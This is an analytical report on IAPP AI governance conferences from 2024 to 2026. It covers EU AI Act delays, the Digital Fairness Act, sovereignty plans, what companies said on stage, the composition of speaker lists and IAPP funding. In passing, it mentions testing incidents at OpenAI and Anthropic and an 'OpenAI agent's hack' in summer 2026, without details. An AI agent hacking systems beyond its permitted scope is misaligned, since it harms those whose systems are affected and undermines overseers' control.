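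The proposal delivers only part of the promise on AI. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes that it covers personalised pricing and AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well in either area. The pricing ban is narrow. It applies when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable and the price is reasonably likely to cause harm. Traders need not collect extra data to find out, and a shop could still use AI to charge most adults different prices for the same shoes.

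Whether the proposal keeps McGrath's promise not to reopen existing law depends on which laws he meant. It repeals the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, and moves its substance into a regulation. The proposal is more cautious with newer digital laws. The Digital Services Act already bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, and the proposal extends a similar ban to every trader with an online interface. It also exempts platforms from its limits on targeted advertising where the Digital Services Act already covers them. Pliauškaitė still sees the proposal as overlapping with several laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and considers it an open question how legislators will fit them together.

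The proposal does worse on burdens. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations, and traders would have only 12 months to prepare once the law was in force. A companion directive does simplify other consumer rules, and influencers would no longer have to give a geographical address in some offers. But in Dublin, McGrath gave in-app purchases as his example of where he wanted to reduce repetitive information. The main proposal would add information to many of those purchases, because sellers would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency.

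The Digital Fairness Act would also let the Commission investigate widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to the blog, this is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. Enforcement of consumer law may therefore shift toward the Commission, as AI supervision has, with the Commission taking the largest cases.

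Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it leaves too much work to users. The proposal includes an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), but the switch helps only people who find and use it. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the proposal may change.

McGrath's speech also came during a debate about lighter GDPR rules for smaller companies. On 24 November 2026 Parliament adopted an exemption from keeping records of data processing for companies with up to 1,000 employees, within certain financial limits. The exemption does not cover processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and it still needs the Council's approval. Speakers at the 2025 conference had recommended using those records to keep track of AI systems, so an exempt company that stops keeping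 them would lose a ready-made inventory.

#### Children and default settings

In a conversation with Helen Dixon, the former Irish data protection commissioner, at the same 2025 session, Ireland's Ombudsman for Children, Niall Muldoon, made a more radical suggestion: design AI products for children first and make adults switch on anything else. He also wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI responsibly instead of punishing them for using it.

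The proposed Digital Fairness Act applies a little of this idea to games. Virtual currencies would be off by default for minors in products aimed at minors or known to attract them, and a parent would have to approve the use of the currencies. Muldoon's version would protect a child whose age the company did not know, because everyone would start with the safe settings. The Digital Fairness Act proposal leaves age checks to a separate proposed EU law on children's online safety, the KIDS Act.

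### From defending the Act to technological sovereignty

Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through Parliament, spoke in the closing session in Brussels on 5 June 2024. According to the IAPP (2024), he argued that the law had arrived at the right time, as AI was entering mainstream use, and that its rules gave industry guidance without hampering innovation. But he said the new institutions and technical standards would have to prove that this form of governance worked.

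The Act had fallen behind on that condition by 2026, when legislators postponed the high-risk duties because authorities were missing and standards were late. The delay does not show whether the rules hamper innovation, since the most demanding ones have never applied.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, gave a keynote on 3 June 2026. He was the Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Omnibus and co-chairs its working group on how the AI Act is applied. After describing the pressure on the EU institutions during the negotiations, he asked, "Who honestly believes regulation is what is truly holding back AI in Europe?" He answered that Europe's problems are "compute, capital and energy" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*).

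McNamara said that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's computing capacity. Its venture capital is fragmented and scarcer than in other regions, so start-ups still move abroad. It also lacks the infrastructure to power data centres that already have approval, and deregulation would not change that. These views are compatible with the delay to the AI Act that the lawmaker had just negotiated, because missing standards are a good reason to postpone a duty even for someone who thinks the duty itself does little harm.

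The evidence since June supports McNamara's view of what Europe lacks more clearly than McNamara's view of regulation. In July the AI Office published expert recommendations on frontier AI, the most capable models. According to McCann FitzGerald, the experts found that most developers of these models are based outside the EU. They called for a strategy on investment, talent and computing, but also for regulatory clarity. The Commission published a blueprint on industrial AI on 30 November. Pliauškaitė reports that the EU's special envoy sees simplified rules as one of four conditions for success, alongside data sharing, certification of models and targeted financing. Legal uncertainty may well be a bigger obstacle for industrial companies that want to use AI in their factories than for developers of frontier models.

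#### Sioli on applying the Act

Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, spoke in the same session. She agreed that Europe needed more infrastructure and talent but defended the Act more directly than McNamara. She argued that people have to trust a technology before they adopt it, so the law helps AI to spread. Smyth had made the same case a year earlier. Sioli gave the example of healthcare, where she wanted hospitals to use AI to improve treatment rather than "simply to 'buy AI'".

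She also said that, to help companies, the AI Office was preparing guidelines and a code of practice and running a service desk for questions about applying the Act. Recurring problems could inform later guidance. She was probably referring to the code on marking AI-generated content, since the Code of Practice for GPAI models had existed for almost a year.

Some of this help arrived very late. The Commission published its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July 2026, 13 days before most of the transparency duties began. Even so, about 190 organisations had signed the code on AI-generated content by the deadline. On 31 July, the Commission opened a complaints channel for companies that build on a GPAI model and cannot get the information they need from its provider. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, cannot document it properly without information about the model inside it.

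Sioli said that models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and test critical security weaknesses at scale, made it more important to address risks "before these systems enter the European market". She said the GPAI Code of Practice helped companies to do so. In July the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity that includes measures to evaluate advanced models. The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then exposed a gap in her argument, because they happened during testing, which the Act may not cover.

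#### The sovereignty package

Both keynotes came back to Europe's dependence on others. McNamara spoke of American protectionism and of a Europe that relies on other countries for the foundations of AI. Sioli listed plans for supercomputers, cloud capacity, semiconductors and large AI computing centres. Hours later, the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which has four parts:

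- The **Chips Act 2.0** would speed up permits for chipmakers and support investment in advanced semiconductors.
- The **Cloud and AI Development Act** would aim to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years and create one EU framework for judging how sovereign a cloud or AI service is.
- An **open-source strategy** would support European alternatives in cloud, AI and cybersecurity.
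- A **roadmap for the energy sector** would connect data centres to the energy system sustainably.

Bracy treats the match between the speeches and the package as a sign that the EU is moving beyond regulation. Sioli's speech is weak evidence of this, because she works for the Commission and would be expected to present its plans. McNamara's is stronger evidence, because he answers to Parliament and had spent months negotiating the AI Act's amendments.

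The package responds most directly to his complaint about computing. It also addresses energy, but offers less on the fragmented venture capital that he blamed for start-ups leaving. The computing target is less ambitious than it sounds. Tripling capacity in five to seven years means growth of about 17% to 25% a year, and Europe's share of the world total would rise only if capacity elsewhere grew more slowly.

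McGrath had used "sovereignty" in a different sense three weeks earlier, at a law firm's AI summit in Dublin. The Law Society of Ireland's *'When data moves, privacy rights travel with it'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "our digital sovereignty ultimately rests on our democratic sovereignty", and that the way the EU governs AI will shape its position in the world. In his view, the AI Act is part of European sovereignty. McNamara would keep the Act too, but he told his audience that Europe had to decide whether it wanted to do more than write the rules.

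## What did companies say about the Act, and who else was on stage?

Three of the largest AI developers sent senior executives to Brussels in June 2024, about a week before the EU signed the Act. None of the three companies opposed regulation, but they wanted different things from it.

### Microsoft, Meta and Google in 2024

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a "regulatory floor", a minimum that would apply everywhere. The IAPP reports that he saw it taking shape in the AI Act, the G7's guiding principles on AI and a UN resolution. He compared AI to electricity because both need expensive infrastructure, and said AI companies had a responsibility to make AI available also to people who could not afford it. Microsoft was investing in data centres around the world, so it had a commercial interest in rules that varied little between countries. A floor would only partly serve that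 interest, because countries could still add stricter rules.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned that AI policies could fragment. According to the IAPP, he thought regulators tended to treat passing a law as a success in itself. He said the Act should be judged by its content, whether authorities would apply it to the technology as it really is, and whether it could apply "evenly across the world". The EU cannot achieve that even application alone, and the world has not moved towards it since. Incrementally Better's *Three Conferences, Too Many Thoughts*, a 2026 newsletter by a member of the IAPP's board, describes a growing patchwork of AI laws in US states and no equivalent federal law.

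Clegg also said that politicians were under pressure to respond to public fears, and that AI systems "don't know anything about the world". This reassurance looks weaker after the OpenAI agent's hack in the summer of 2026, which a regulator can worry about without deciding what the agent knew.

Matt Brittin, Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, thought the greatest risk was "missing the moment". He said Google supported regulation but would not wait for it before developing products. He recalled an Italian data regulator comparing technology to a fork, which can be used to eat spaghetti or to stab someone's hand. "We don't ban forks," he said, "but we have consequences for their misuse."

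The comparison fits the Act's prohibitions fairly well, because most of them ban a use of AI rather than the underlying technology. It fits the high-risk rules badly, because the maker of a recruitment tool, for example, must manage risks and write documentation before selling it, even if no one ever misuses it. Of the three executives, Brittin was therefore furthest from the Act's approach and Smith was closest.

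### Vallor's warning about generative AI

Shannon Vallor, a professor of the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, spoke in the same opening session as Smith. She praised AI systems built for one purpose with specific data, such as those that predict cancer, reduce sepsis or help find landmines. She worried that "energy-hungry" generative AI might be drawing money, talent and attention away from them. Smith spoke of building the equivalent of power plants, which gives some idea of the sums involved.

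She called AI a mirror of human values and past decisions. Her examples of harm included algorithms that discriminated against Black patients and others that unfairly targeted families receiving child welfare benefits in the Netherlands. She argued that such results did not have to define how people use AI, and that the thing to fear was a loss of human confidence and freedom.

Regulation has followed a course similar to the one Vallor described in the industry. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026, but the high-risk duties, which cover many decisions about public benefits, were delayed until December 2027.

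### Anthropic, OpenAI and Akara in 2025

In Dublin a year later, Anthropic and OpenAI sent lawyers to the keynote panel, and the discussion turned to compliance. Ronan Davy, an associate general counsel at Anthropic, said that case law, industry standards and regulators' methods would take time to develop, and that "there is going to be ambiguity, and that's OK" (IAPP, 2025). He told companies to expect the compliance programme they built for the first day to keep changing. He had not seen a standard way to set up a compliance team, but more companies were handling overlapping EU laws together.

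Events over the next year supported his advice. The EU postponed the high-risk duties and rewrote the AI literacy duty, so even a careful programme from May 2025 would have needed revision. Large companies can follow his advice more easily, because revising a programme repeatedly costs money.

Emma Redmond, who held a similar post at OpenAI, said in Dublin that companies used to the GDPR were better placed to meet the Act's requirements. She also said OpenAI wanted to know how parts of the unfinished Code of Practice would work. Finding out, she said, depended on a working relationship in which regulators explained their interpretation and the company explained what it was trying to do. She had not seen "so many authorities involved in one area" before.

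Some of the uncertainty came from technology companies, which were pushing for more favourable terms in the draft code. This frustrated civil society groups, as well as lawmakers who had worked on the Act. The IAPP does not name the companies.

The third panellist, Niamh Donnelly, co-founded Akara, an Irish company whose robot disinfects hospitals. She said that the long history of healthcare regulation had given her compliance team a strong starting point. The robot uses an infrared camera instead of an ordinary one to protect people's privacy. Donnelly suggested that developers check whether a sensor needs all the data it collects. Companies could follow this advice, the most concrete reported from the panel, without waiting for guidance on the Act.

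Roccia drew more general lessons from the same session. She concluded that organisations should work out which problem they want AI to solve, involve several departments and choose a governance model that suits their size and sector, and that AI tools could help to manage AI. She noticed that attention was moving from existential risks to more immediate ones, such as job losses.

### Which companies signed the Code of Practice?

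Most of the AI developers that spoke at the conferences later signed the code. Kroet (2025) reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM were among the first 26 companies to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in September 2026, also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as signatories.

Meta is not on the list. Clegg's speech is poor evidence of why, because he gave it 13 months before the Commission published the code. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is not on the list either. One of its lawyers was listed as a speaker for the 2025 conference. The code is not meant for robot makers such as Akara.

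Companies that do not sign the code must still comply with the Act, but they have to prove it another way. Signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on applying the code consistently. The taskforce gives OpenAI something close to the working relationship that Redmond asked for.

### What companies said in 2026

The speaker list for the second Dublin edition includes staff from OpenAI, Google, Cohere and IBM, but none of them gave a keynote. No public report appears to quote them on the Act. The best account of a company discussion comes from firms that mostly use AI rather than develop it.

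Martin Woodward of the staffing company Randstad led a panel with speakers from Boston Consulting Group, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the law firm Bird & Bird. They discussed "distributed innovation", in which departments adopt AI tools on their own, often before the organisation has rules for them. Employees also bring in their own AI or buy cheap subscriptions that bypass the usual checks. According to the IAPP, the panel listed inconsistent standards, undocumented models, gaps in liability and weaker human oversight among the risks.

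For example, if a branch manager takes out a monthly subscription to software that sorts CVs, the employer becomes its deployer under the Act. If the compliance team does not know about the software, it cannot arrange human oversight.

The panellists proposed spreading AI governance expertise across the organisation and sharing lessons from early projects, rather than slowing adoption. BCG's Anne Kleppe, who trained as an engineer, said teams should set limits on a system while they are building it. Speakers in 2025 had already described a version of the problem. Forvis Mazars heard "many times over" that "the horse has bolted", and suggested making approved tools more appealing than unapproved ones.

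The *Incrementally Better* newsletter is more critical. Its author spoke on a panel in Dublin and attended two other conferences in the same month, so some observations may come from those. Several sessions discussed recruitment, where the number of applications per job has grown so much that human oversight is hard to ensure. AI agents make oversight even harder, because nobody can approve each of the thousands of actions an agent may take in a short time. Speakers pointed out that the Act does not easily accommodate looser monitoring, and many recommended Singapore's framework for AI agents.

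The author also heard few details about what complying with the high-risk rules involves, such as how companies set up a risk management system and what it costs them. This is a notable gap so close to the original deadline, though the author partly excuses it because the technical standards were unfinished. The author also doubts that the Act's approach is effective or flexible enough.

Barry Scannell of William Fry told the AI Omnibus panel that because the standards were important, lawyers would have to become comfortable with "deeply technical territory", and engineers with law. His fellow panellist Anita Prinzie wanted more technical experts to help write the standards, which she thought would make them quicker to finish and more useful.

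### Who was on the speaker lists?

The IAPP's *Speakers* page lists 92 people for Brussels in 2024. The IAPP listed 98 for Dublin the day before the 2025 conference, and had listed 72 for the 2026 conference by 4 May, a month before it took place.

The table counts each person once, under the first current post on the list. "AI developers" are companies that make general-purpose models. "Other companies" includes trade associations and two people who have company job titles but no listed employer. AI auditors count as consultancies, and think tanks as civil society. "Other" covers government departments, public services, international organisations, IAPP representatives and one former regulator.

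| Type of speaker | Brussels 2024 | Dublin 2025 | Dublin 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions and bodies | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| National regulators | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| AI developers | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Other companies | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| Law firms and consultancies | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Academia and civil society | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | **92** | **98** | **72** |

Some people could fit in more than one row. Cornelia Kutterer, for example, counts as an academic in 2024 and 2025 but also runs a consultancy. Moving a few such people would not change the overall pattern. Companies, law firms and consultancies supplied 70% of the names in 2024, 66% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. EU bodies and national regulators together never supplied more than 10%, although their speakers gave several of the keynotes.

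Each speaker list reflects one point in time and is incomplete. The 2024 list omits Leonardo Cervera-Navas and Elizabeth Kelly, who spoke on the supervision panel, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who interviewed Clegg. Another IAPP version of the 2025 list includes speakers from Amazon and Cohere but omits Redmond and Donnelly.

The 2026 figures are the least reliable. The IAPP advertised more than 90 speakers, and at least eleven people who took part are missing from the May list. The IAPP later added Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute to the keynote speakers, and RegHorizon mentions a panel with Jean Carberry of Ireland's enterprise department. No published account links any of the eleven to a university or campaign group. The fall in academic and civil society speakers is therefore probably real, but the final list may have included more than one such speaker.

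### Who shapes the programme?

The IAPP's page for the 2026 conference lists nine agenda chairs. Eight work for companies, including Booking.com, the analytics firm SAS and the digital arm of the supermarket chain ALDI. The ninth is head of IT compliance at Bocconi University in Milan. None works for a regulator, a campaign group or a developer of general-purpose models. Two of the chairs, Andrew Harrison and Clara Sikorski, were also on the speaker list.

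Chairs with these jobs might well prefer sessions on practical compliance, and the programme had many. But it is unclear from the page how much influence the chairs had over the programme, and no list of chairs for 2024 or 2025 appears to be public.

#### Sponsors

The clearest case of a sponsor on stage is the 2026 panel on the Code of Practice. Laura De Boel, a partner at the sponsor Wilson Sonsini, spoke alongside a lawyer from Google, which had signed the code. The IAPP disclosed the sponsorship in the programme, but the published line-up included nobody from the AI Office or from the civil society groups that wanted a stricter code. De Boel was also on the 2025 speaker list, so the firm's money may not be why she was invited.

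The IAPP sells speaking opportunities. Its packages for the 2026 London conference include them, along with a booth, banners and videos. In *Sponsors and exhibitors*, its page for the 2027 Washington summit, the IAPP invites companies to "build credibility with roundtables, panels and speaking opportunities" and to meet people who influence purchases. *2026 sponsors and exhibitors*, the equivalent page for Dublin, lists palladium, gold and silver sponsors and offers them the chance to "establish your credentials in the field", but does not specify whether any of these levels included a place on a panel.

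#### The IAPP's own income

The IAPP is a non-profit association that earns most of its money from selling services. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, which reproduces the association's US tax returns, gives a breakdown for 2022:

| Source of income, 2022 | Amount | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Training and certification | $18.9 million | 32% |
| Events | $18.7 million | 32% |
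| Membership dues | $12.9 million | 22% |
| Advertising and publications | $3.1 million | 5% |

The IAPP's total revenue rose from $58.3 million in 2022 to $71.3 million in 2024, the year it launched its AI governance exam. ProPublica's summary for 2024 does not separate AI governance revenue from privacy revenue, so the exam's share of the growth is unknown.

Casovan, who works for the IAPP, wrote after the 2026 conference that the profession was "a form of critical infrastructure". That may be true, but the IAPP sells training and gains when companies believe that AI governance needs trained and certified specialists.

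There is no evidence that this interest changed what speakers said, and some of their advice was inconvenient for the IAPP. Speakers in 2025 recommended adapting existing GDPR processes, which could reduce demand for new AI specialists, although it would suit the IAPP's many privacy members.

#### Neutrality and critics

The IAPP does not take policy positions, but speakers at individual sessions can. The IAPP's *AI Act vs Innovation* describes a 2026 session meant to break "the myth" that governance holds back innovation. The session's title presupposes an answer to a question that Brittin and Tudorache had disagreed about in Brussels, though that answer may be the speakers' view and not the association's.

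The conferences have also included speakers from organisations that scrutinise companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, was on the speaker lists in 2024 and 2025. Data protection authorities from France, Ireland, the Netherlands and the UK each appear at least once. The 2026 keynote speaker Agnieszka Piotrowska, an author and filmmaker, urged people to take an active part in developing AI.

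Four members of the IAPP's 2024 board appear on the conferences' speaker lists, including Simon McDougall of the data company ZoomInfo, who was on a keynote panel in 2026. The *Incrementally Better* newsletter suggests that board members still feel free to criticise, since its author complained publicly about what the conferences had left out.

### How reliable are the published accounts?

The IAPP's reports mostly cover the keynotes, so much less is known about the breakout sessions, where most speakers appeared. Two accounts of the 2025 keynote panel agree on the main points, but IAPP employees wrote both.

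The outside accounts come from participants with something to promote. Forvis Mazars, for example, held its reception on a boat and published a photograph of the IAPP's president on board. In its post, the firm recommends "partnering with external experts", a service it sells.

Company speakers had reason to be careful too, because regulators and potential customers were in the audience. Their remarks are good evidence of the positions they wanted to present in public, but weaker evidence of how they were preparing for the Act. The IAPP publishes the 2026 slides for free, which allows a partial check, but the slides don't record how speakers answered audience questions.
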